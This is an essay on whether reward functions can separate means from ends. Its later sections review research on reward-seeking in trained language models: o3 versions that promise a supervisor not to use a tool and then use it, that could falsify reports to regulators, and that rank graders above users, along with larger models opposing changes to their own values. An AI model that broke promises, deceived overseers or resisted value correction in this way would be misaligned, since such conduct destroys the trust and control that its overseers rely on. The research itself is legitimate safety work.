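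Transitivity is harder to give up. Suppose someone always prefers whichever of two flats is better on more counts. Flat A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and light, and C beats A on size and light. Her preferences would form a cycle, and no flat would be best. Bowling and colleagues think that no coherent goal can involve such a cycle, and most people who noticed one in their own preferences would probably change their rule.

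Limits break independence. Hamidi and Deacon's example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose it wants as much food as possible with at most a 1 percent risk of death per day:

| Place | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |
| Meadow | 4 | 1% |
| Forest | 10 | 2% |

The meadow is better than the forest because the forest's risk is over the limit. But suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the animal goes out or stays in its burrow. Going to the forest on heads then brings 5 units of food at an average risk of 1 percent, which is within the limit, while going to the meadow on heads brings only 2 units. Adding the same chance of staying at home to both options therefore makes the forest better, reversing the preference.

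The animal's best plan is to go to the forest on half of all days, but no reward function can make this the only best policy, because every reward function has at least one best policy that involves no random choice. If the reward function subtracts 5 units of food for each percentage point of risk, the forest and the burrow tie at 0. Going out half the time is then a best policy, but so is going out every day, which carries twice the permitted risk.

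Strict priorities violate continuity. Suppose a parent puts a child's safety above any amount of money. She would like an extra 10 euros, and continuity implies that some tiny risk to the child would exactly offset them, but she says that any risk, however small, would outweigh them. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions can't express such priorities between two separate aims, except in degenerate cases. But parents accept tiny risks when, for example, they drive a child to a cheaper shop, so perhaps few people hold this end as strictly as they say.

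The cook's preferences violate the fifth axiom because she prefers pasta for dinner after a fish lunch, and fish after a pasta lunch. The axiom allows an earlier event to weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but not to reverse it.

### One rate of discounting

Most MDPs also use the same discount factor at every step, which further limits the ends a reward function can express. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines someone who walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and routes with jumps have their own utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and four of the routes with jumps give utilities of −30 for staying on the low path and −20 for the middle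 one. This wrongly ranks the low path below the middle one, and no other fixed discount factor fits all the utilities.

Suppose each extra step of delay on the high path shrinks the difference between two later routes by 20 percent, while each extra step on the middle path shrinks it by 10 percent. This isn't obviously irrational, but no single discount factor fits both paths, because the high path needs 0.8 and the middle path needs 0.9.

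Pitis uses seven axioms to derive a more general rule, in which the discount factor depends on the state and action. This factor may exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. He also proves that an ordinary MDP with a fixed discount factor can reproduce the utility of the best policy, but it may misstate how good the other policies are. A fixed discount factor is therefore less of a problem for finding the best policy than for measuring how much each mistake matters.

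### Several aims and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate want the reward function to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right policy optimal, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

By this standard, a single reward function can combine several aims only as a weighted sum. Suppose a parent wants the worse-off of two children to do as well as possible. One policy gives the children 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives them 4 each. The parent prefers the third, but no positive weights make it the best. If each child has a weight of 1, the third policy scores 8 and the others score 10. Giving one child more weight only increases the lead of the policy that favours that child. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which shows that, under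 certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

One remedy is to use rewards made of several separate numbers instead of one. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) returns to the two-state case of Abel and colleagues. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura proves that these rewards can express strictly more than single-number rewards.

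Attitudes to risk are similarly difficult to express in a reward function. Skalse and Abate's example is someone who prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher average. Economists often describe such a person with a utility that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. A modeller can write the square root into the reward function for a single payment, but this fails for several payments because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. For example, payments of 9 and 16 total 25, whose square root is 5, but their square roots add up to 7.

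Skalse and Abate prove that no other choice of rewards would help. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every possible course of events in the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it cannot be a nonlinear function of the other, such as its square root. The result has an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible past, but a reward function tailored to one tree may give the wrong results elsewhere.

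An agent that dislikes risk sometimes needs to remember what it has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 gives a total of exactly 1, with no variance. If the agent scores each plan by subtracting 3 times the variance from the average, the first plan scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The better plan depends on the first amount received, so a Markov reward can't produce it unless the state records that amount.

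Penalising variance also breaks independence, and a better memory doesn't fix this. The same agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but it also prefers a sure 0 to a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it would turn down a free chance of winning something.

The economist Maurice Allais described a more tempting violation in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 percent chance of a million replaced by nothing in each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure million to prefer the 11 percent chance too. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behavior is distinct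 from their goals. That is a fair reply if the people who choose this way would, on reflection, call it a mistake, but some of them stand by their choices.

### Wholes and their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In one of his examples, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does consciousness by itself, but consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. He called such wholes "organic wholes".

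An MDP can represent this example. The object and the awareness of it exist at the same time, so one state can contain both. The value function adds up rewards across time, but R can give a single state any number, even one that isn't the sum of the values of its parts.

Wholes that are spread over time are harder to express with a reward function. Moore thought that a crime followed by punishment could be less bad than the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. Punishing someone who has done nothing only makes things worse. So the earlier crime reverses whether a future with punishment is better than one without it, just as lunch reverses which future is better for the cook.

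Another example is a life that gets better, which many people would choose over one that gets worse, even if both contain the same good and bad times. Let the bad half of a life have reward b and the good half reward g. The improving life is worth b + γg and the declining life is worth g + γb, so the improving life is worth more only if (1 − γ)b exceeds (1 − γ)g. If γ is below 1, this requires b to be larger than g, but then a life with two bad halves would be worth more than a life with two good ones. A discount factor above 1, which Pitis allows for limited periods, would make the improving life worth more, but only by giving more weight to whatever comes later, not because the life improved.

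### Options that nobody takes

Suppose one student can enter any profession and chooses nursing, while another becomes a nurse because her government makes her. If their lives are otherwise the same, their lives have the same value in an ordinary MDP. V* depends only on the best action available in each state, so an option the agent would never take adds nothing to it.

Having more options can help an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. But the first student may value her freedom even if she always knew she would choose nursing. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point by comparing a person who fasts with a person who starves. They eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten.

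Skalse and Abate call such aims modal, because they concern what is possible and not just what happens. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. The agent doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a place from which it can't. They prove that for any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies by how well they follow the instruction. For instance, a designer could list every place with no way back and penalise entering it. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the aim only appears to depend on what is possible.

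To express the aim of staying where there is a way out, a reward function needs a list of the rooms that have one. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. A philosopher describing one person's ends in one known world can make the list, but a designer sending a robot into an unfamiliar building can't. Skalse and Abate conclude that reward functions are largely unable to capture such aims satisfactorily. The list also doesn't record why each room is rewarded, so if someone locks a room's only exit, the room keeps its reward even though the reason for it is gone.

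An aim may also concern what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can make one better than the other from the start state, because both lead to the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption. However, someone might want to be a person who would not betray a friend, even if nobody ever tests her, and this seems a perfectly good end.

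### Writing the past into the state

The usual reply to the cook example, and to Moore, is that the model has too few states. If "dinner after fish" and "dinner after pasta" are separate states, a reward of 1 for serving the other dish expresses the cook's aim. Under this reward function, she can also serve fish first on some days and pasta first on others, which she would presumably accept.

According to Bowling and colleagues, the first four axioms alone are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each event is then how much that event changes the utility of the history so far. Such a reward can express the examples of the cook, the improving life, and punishment that follows a crime. It still can't express incomparable ends or limits on average risk, because each breaks one of the first four axioms.

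The drawback of history-based rewards is the number of possible histories. A choice between two dishes at two meals a day allows 16,384 histories in a week and more than a billion billion in 30 days. An agent normally learns a state's value by returning to it, but a complete history never recurs within a single life. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning.

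Enlarging the set of states also makes part of the cook's end look like a means. Her lunch has a reward of 0 and her dinner has a reward of 1, so lunch has only continuation value and looks like a means to dinner. But she wants the varied day, and lunch is as much a part of that as dinner. Moore insisted on the difference between a part and a means. One could replace a means and still have the same end, but a whole can't exist without its parts. The modeller could divide the reward differently between the two meals, as in potential-based shaping, but no division would show that lunch is part of something valuable.

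In practice, a short summary of the past is often enough. The cook has to remember only the last meal. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a single quantity to the state, which they call stock. It is a running total of past rewards, updated at every step:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Suppose an agent wants a total discounted return as close as possible to 10. It starts with a stock of −10. If γ = 0.9 and the first reward is 4, the new stock is (−10 + 4) / 0.9, or about −6.67. Dividing by 0.9 accounts for the discount on later rewards, so the agent needs a further return of about 6.67, measured from the next step, to reach its target. The agent needs no information about the past beyond the current state and stock.

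With this addition, an agent can pursue many ends that ordinary rewards can't express. It can improve the average of its worst outcomes, or keep several quantities near set levels, as the body does with temperature and salt. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent to play the video game Pong, then made it finish with different chosen scores by changing only the stock it started with.

One of the method's limits resembles procrastination. Suppose an agent wants only a return greater than 0. At each step, it can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice again. Waiting one more step looks as good as taking the reward now, because the later reward would still bring the return above 0. An agent that breaks this tie in favour of waiting therefore waits forever. To guarantee good results in endless tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues require that a small change in the return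 never makes a sudden difference to how good the return is, and "greater than 0" fails this requirement. They don't know whether the requirement is strictly necessary.

A stock also records amounts but not their order. If the cook counts fish as 1 and pasta as −1 and aims for an undiscounted total of 0, she may serve fish for 30 days and then pasta for 30 days.

A reward also means something different when the agent's objective depends on its stock, the running total of its rewards. If an agent wants a total of 10, a reward of 1 moves it closer to that target when the total is 6 and further away when the total is 12. The agent's end is then defined by the rule for which totals are good, and the rewards are only quantities to be counted. So R can no longer be read in the usual way, as a statement of what the agent wants for its own sake.

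### Do the states already contain values?

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that how people divide the world into states is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. But when she plans a meal, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and her days still begin at sunset. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something different. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life but also still values parts of her religious one.

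On the opposing view, an agent's states only reflect its values. Aronowitz imagines designers who build one robot to trim the hedges of a maze, one to find the way through it and one to clear its paths. The first needs to represent the height of the hedges, the second the layout, and the third the weight of the obstacles. An observer could guess each robot's job from its states. But the designers chose those states to suit the rewards, so the states contain no values of their own.

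People's divisions have other sources. In an experiment that Aronowitz cites, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Old divisions also persist in memory, since revising them every time a person's values changed would take a lot of effort. Aronowitz limits her argument to agents with limited computing power, because an ideal agent could rank its options the same way however it divided them.

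There is good evidence that people don't choose their divisions to fit their present rewards, but it is less clear that the divisions are values. French speakers who notice a turn don't necessarily care about turns. Masha's question about meat and dairy could be a habit, like the lever-pressing of a well-trained rat. It would help to know whether she would feel she had lost something if she stopped asking it.

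A weaker claim seems right, though, namely that a reward function can give different numbers only to things that the states distinguish. If Masha's states didn't separate meat from dairy, she couldn't prefer one to the other. A reward function couldn't express the cook's aim until her states included what she had served for lunch, so the choice of states partly specified her end.

### Are ends just means that are hard to replace?

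Some people doubt that ends and means are deeply different. They think we start life with a few wants, find methods of satisfying them, and then build further plans on those methods until the methods are hard to give up. On this view, an end is a goal that many other goals depend on. For example, someone might take up running to lose weight, then make friends at a running club and move house to be near a park. If a drug later kept her weight down, she would probably go on running.

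But being hard to replace isn't the same as being an end. Many people depend on a job for decades without coming to want it for its own sake, and others love an activity the first time they try it. A revaluation test could also distinguish an end from a means that is hard to replace. If the runner lost interest on learning that running no longer led to anything else, running was still a means.

A fixed reward function leaves out how means can turn into ends over time. A modeller could add "has come to love running" to the state and reward running more when that is true. But an agent that maximised this reward would have a reason to acquire whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy, and few people think about their own ends in that way.

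Abel and Ho give another reason to question the distinction. They suggest that a reward function is only a way of writing down a preference among policies. If so, the theorems about what rewards can't express show the limits of one notation among many. Abel and Ho list others, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (a formal language for statements such as "never do this until that has happened"). Many can express more than Markov rewards can, but some, such as strict priorities, don't allow the step-by-step calculation that the Bellman equation makes possible.

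One of Abel and Ho's examples suggests that it matters whether an agent represents its ends separately from how it pursues them, even if only the preference over behaviour has meaning. A rat sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and sometimes the big cheese and a small pink one. It has a good route for each case, and the routes bend in different directions. If the rat wants all three cheeses and averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, but if it combines the two goals before planning, it can find a route that collects all three.

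## Do trained AI systems keep means and ends apart?

The reward function of an MDP represents what the agent wants. The developers of an AI system use reward for a different purpose. They let the system act, score what it does, and use the scores to adjust the numbers inside it. After training, the system usually runs without any reward, so what it has come to want is a separate question. ("Want" here describes how a system's behaviour depends on its beliefs, and implies nothing about feelings.)

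### Reward as a training signal

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, training changes the weights so that actions that scored better than the alternatives become more likely. Suppose a network uses a trick on 10 percent of its attempts at a task. The trick scores well, so each round of training adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of its odds. After 5 rounds the network uses the trick on 58 percent of its attempts, and after 10 rounds on 94 percent. This can happen even if the network contains no information about the reward.

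The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses equations of this kind to forecast how training will change a language model. The forecast for a behaviour depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning begins and on how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The equation for reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation for behaviour predicted whether a bad habit would spread or die out under different reward functions, and the developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. Neither the predictions nor their use required information about why the model behaved as it did.

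In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume a trained agent wants reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the reward were about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later finds out about the button, it could press it itself, but it has no obvious reason to, because training has never strengthened a tendency to press buttons.

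*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned as much reward as looking for the coin.

Turner's argument applies best to networks that training has shaped without giving them a reward function to use when choosing actions. Some other systems do choose actions by their expected reward. For example, a planner that solves the Bellman equation does this, and R is its target.

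The argument also depends on what the agent tries during training. If the robot had pressed the button by accident and received reward, training would have strengthened button pressing too. With enough exploration, training would lead to the policy with the highest reward, regardless of how the network computed it.

A third objection is that language models know a lot about how developers train them. A model that can work out what its grader checks may learn to aim at that directly, though experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

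### Keys that open nothing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues came close to directly testing whether an agent confuses a means with an end. They trained agents in randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest gave a reward and used up one key, while picking up a key gave no reward. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents tended to collect more keys than they could use.

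Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests, and opening a chest gives a reward of 10. Without discounting, every key is worth 10, because it always lets the agent open one more chest. A reward of 10 for each key and nothing for the chests would give the same return to any agent that used all its keys. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the first three keys are still worth 10 each and the rest are worth nothing. An agent that wanted only chests and understood the maze would stop after collecting three keys.

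Collecting extra keys doesn't prove that the agents wanted keys for their own sake. They may have relied on stored values that were correct in training but wrong in the test. Or they may have had a habit of heading for the nearest key, with no estimate of what it was worth.

Giving an agent more experience is a less useful test for a neural network than it was for the lever-pressing rats. If developers trained the agent further in mazes with spare keys, it would probably stop collecting them. But we couldn't tell whether the training had corrected an out-of-date estimate or removed a desire, because the same update can do either.

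Developers who only want an agent that opens chests can fix this fairly simply by including mazes with few chests in the training, so that collecting every key is no longer a good strategy. Højmark and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy for an agent that has learned the wrong target. They warn that it may not work when the wrong target is the grader's approval, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve of scores well in every environment the developers add.

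### Whose side does the model take?

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes two things that can go wrong with reward and that people often confuse. In reward-hacking, a model gets high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. In reward-seeking, a model reasons about what would get high reward and acts on that.

The racing boat that circled in a lagoon was reward-hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward model. A programming model might be reward-seeking without reward-hacking. For example, it might write honest code because it predicts that a grader would probably notice if it cheated on the tests. This is the intended behaviour, but the model would lose that reason for it if it predicted that nobody was checking.

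Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. They measured it by changing those beliefs, but avoided writing the grader's preferences into the prompt because models often recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose the users' preferred option because it concluded that graders would reward that choice.

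Instead, the researchers trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook pages. In some documents, the grader gives higher marks for one style of code. In others, users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite style. The documents describe only what each party wants, because a model might imitate any AI systems that appeared in them.

The two parties must want conflicting things for the test to work. In early trials, the researchers taught models about one party at a time, and this failed even on models whose loyalties they knew. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and switched to that style. Similarly, a model that learns only what its grader likes might adopt it to please users, assuming they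 like the same thing.

For each comparison, the researchers therefore made two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader wants style f and the other party wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of invented text, half of it about each party.

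The researchers applied this to four successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. These form six pairs, and testing each pair with three features of coding style in two directions required 36 copies of each version. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

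The versions increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and less certain on the other two. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the law, so training hadn't just made the model more responsive to the documents in general.

Preferences about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing the task. They asked a model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, which it needed in order to finish. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

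| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each model's written reasoning often showed what it was weighing. One late copy wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, and that the tests would fail if it kept its word. It then promised not to use the tool, and used it. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

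The late version broke its promise about as often with the 87 percent condition as it had before reading any documents. Only the documents in which the grader rewards honesty changed how often it did so. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that any text about honesty makes a model more honest, so it is better to compare two copies with each other than to compare a copy with its original.

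To check the method against known preferences, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had.

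The safety organisation Redwood Research had separately trained models to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. Learning to cheat raised the gap less for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The rise during training may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find it. A result from one open model can't overturn the results for o3, which was trained differently, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

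### Is approval an end or a means?

A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or because a model with poor grades gets retrained, and retraining could take away its other goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, states that its definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish these two cases.

A value function can give approval the same value whether approval is rewarded in itself or only leads to a later reward. Suppose approval has a reward of 9 for one model and leads to no further reward. For another model, approval has a reward of 0 but leads at the next step to keeping its goals, which has a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, approval has a value of 9 for both. If breaking a promise is the way to win approval, both models have equally strong reasons to break it.

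The documents changed the models' beliefs about which behaviour earns approval. In terms of the revaluation tests used on people, the researchers changed a route and left the worth of the destination alone. The late version's response shows that keeping a promise was largely a means for it, or at least that it gave way to something else. To find out whether approval was a means too, someone would have to change what approval leads to:

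| What the model comes to believe | Model that wants approval itself | Model that wants to avoid retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The grader now rewards honesty | Becomes more honest | Becomes more honest |
| Grades no longer lead to retraining | Still seeks approval | Stops seeking approval |

The lower row is based on an observation by Højmark and colleagues that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy graders who can't affect anything it cares about. The invented documents could in principle teach a model that its grades have no consequences. Testing the model after that resembles emptying the chest and watching whether the agent still goes for the key.

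The result could still be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. For example, a model might value a high score as an end, but only if the score is used in training. It would stop pursuing grades that had no effect on training, and so would a model that sought high scores only as a means of avoiding retraining.

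Asking a model what it values also isn't enough to tell whether it values something as an end or as a means. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a version of o3 describes graders as its top priority, above the user's instructions. That tells us how it ranks the two when they conflict, but not whether it values satisfying graders for its own sake. A person may put keeping her job above everything else for a week without wanting the job for its own sake.

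Reward-seeking may spread during training because it can help with many kinds of task. If developers train a model on a hundred kinds of task, a habit that helps with one kind gets stronger only when that kind comes up, while working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. *Physics of RL*, which studies a mathematical toy model, therefore proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it starts very rare, provided that training is diverse enough.

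Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. These pressures could favour one kind of reward-seeker over the other only if the two behaved differently, and so earned different rewards, at some point in training. If both always do what earns the best grade, their rewards are the same and training favours neither.

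### Fitting a value function to a model's preferences

A more direct approach is to ask a language model how much it values various states and check whether the answers fit together as means and ends should. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* as part of a larger study of language models' preferences.

The researchers described two outcomes to a model, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked which it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because models with no preference tended to give the same letter every time.

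From many such choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, which has an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

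To test for instrumental value, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small processes. Each has two starting states and two end states, and each starting state leads to each end state with a certain probability. They then fitted rewards for the two end states so that the resulting value function matched the model's utilities for all four states as closely as possible. They call the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss.

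Suppose the starting states are working hard and taking it easy, and the end states are getting a promotion and being passed over. Hard work leads to the promotion 70 percent of the time and taking it easy does so 20 percent of the time. If a model's utility is 10 for the promotion and 0 for being passed over, a value function without discounting gives

V(working hard) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

V(taking it easy) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

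Hard work raises the chance of promotion by 50 percentage points, so the utilities of the starting states should differ by 5, half the gap between the end states. The difference should be half the gap whatever the two end states are worth. The fit uses two adjustable numbers to match four utilities, so each process provides two tests that the fit could fail.

The loss fell substantially as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also gave more consistent answers in general. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. The loss may have fallen only because the utilities were less noisy.

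The researchers' control makes this unlikely. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the loss was much higher. The example shows why if we swap its probabilities, so that hard work leads to promotion 20 percent of the time and taking it easy does so 70 percent of the time. If the model's utilities are still 10, 0, 7 and 2, the rewards with the smallest squared error are about 7.9 for the promotion and 1.9 for being passed over. Working hard then has a value of 3.1, far below the model's utility of 7, and taking it easy has a value of 6.1, far above the model's utility of 2. The larger models' utilities therefore fit realistic probabilities much better than unrealistic ones.

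### What a good fit can show

The test assigns all the reward to the end states. Suppose a model gives hard work a utility of 9, of which 7 comes from the chance of promotion and 2 is the reward for the work itself. This model separates means from ends perfectly, but the test counts the 2 as a misfit.

Allowing rewards on the starting states wouldn't improve the test, because one could then solve the Bellman equation for rewards that fit any four utilities perfectly. The test is informative only because it assumes in advance which states are ends.

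A model can also fit well without any instrumental value. It might assign terminal values of 10, 0, 7 and 2 to the four states and have zero loss without connecting hard work with promotion.

This possibility matters for language models because they learn from human writing. People usually write about hard work with approval, partly because it often leads to good things. A model could learn this approval as an association, just as an agent can store a value of 10 for the key room without any record of the chest. The associations would be strongest where the real connections are strongest, and larger models would learn them more accurately. These associations would produce a low loss with realistic probabilities and a high loss with unrealistic ones, as Mazeika and colleagues found.

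A model's utilities would show planning only if they changed when the connections between means and ends changed. An experimenter could tell the model that a company promotes people by lottery, or that it promotes the laziest, and then ask about working hard there. If the model planned, its utility for hard work would fall, and the value function would still fit its utilities using the new probabilities. If it relied on associations, it would still prefer hard work. This is the revaluation test again, and it is convenient to run on language models because each conversation can start afresh.

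Another part of the study provides some evidence of more flexible reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, without stating probabilities. In the more capable models, the utility of such an event was close to the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. A continuation value is calculated the same way. However, a Democratic victory is a less specific description of a particular Democrat's victory, not a means to it. The result therefore shows that models combine values and probabilities, but provides little evidence about how they treat means.

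Models' choices about money fit an ordinary value function less well. The researchers offered models 1,000 dollars now or a different amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and more capable models generally fit one better. In a simple hyperbolic curve, a reward is worth 1/2 of its full amount after one month, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The first month multiplies its value by 0.5, the second by about 0.67 and the third by 0.75, so no single γ can reproduce the curve. The promotion test couldn't detect this because its end states are only one step away.

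The study's results on power have a similar difficulty. The researchers rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI system and compared the ratings with the models' utilities. Most models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and larger models generally disliked coercive power. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. Power and stable values are standard examples of useful means, but a correlation can't show whether a model favours them because they are useful.

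It is also unclear how far these utilities guide behaviour. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-utility option just over 60 percent of the time. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may do better on all of these measures, but the test would still depend on the assumption that only the end states have reward.

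### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for values in a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predicted a model's utility for an outcome from the model's internal activity while it read a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the model's choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe for utility gives a single number for each outcome, like V, and doesn't separate out the part that comes from R.

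The temporal-difference error, the gap that an agent closes as it learns values step by step, is more informative. A system that calculates it must use the current reward as well as its value estimates for two states. Gershman (2025) notes in *Subjective functions* that dopamine neurons in animals are thought to signal errors of this kind.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Can Demircan and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in a language model. The researchers studied Llama 3 70B, an open model that its developers had trained only to predict text. They gave it simple reinforcement learning tasks in written form, and it learned to predict good choices from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active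 at once. Some components closely matched temporal-difference errors, and interfering with them disrupted the model's estimates of value.

So a language model can track rewards and values within a task. But those rewards are points described in the prompt, and a model can track them without having them as its own goal, just as a reader can follow a character's hopes without sharing them.

Studies of grader awareness give more direct evidence of what a model itself pursues. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's published findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation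 of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

That experiment shows that the representation influences what the model does. The representation would have this influence whether approval was an end for the model or a way to protect something else, because the model needs information about what the grader wants in either case. Researchers could try to distinguish the two cases by teaching the model that its grades have no consequences and measuring whether the representation still affects its choices.
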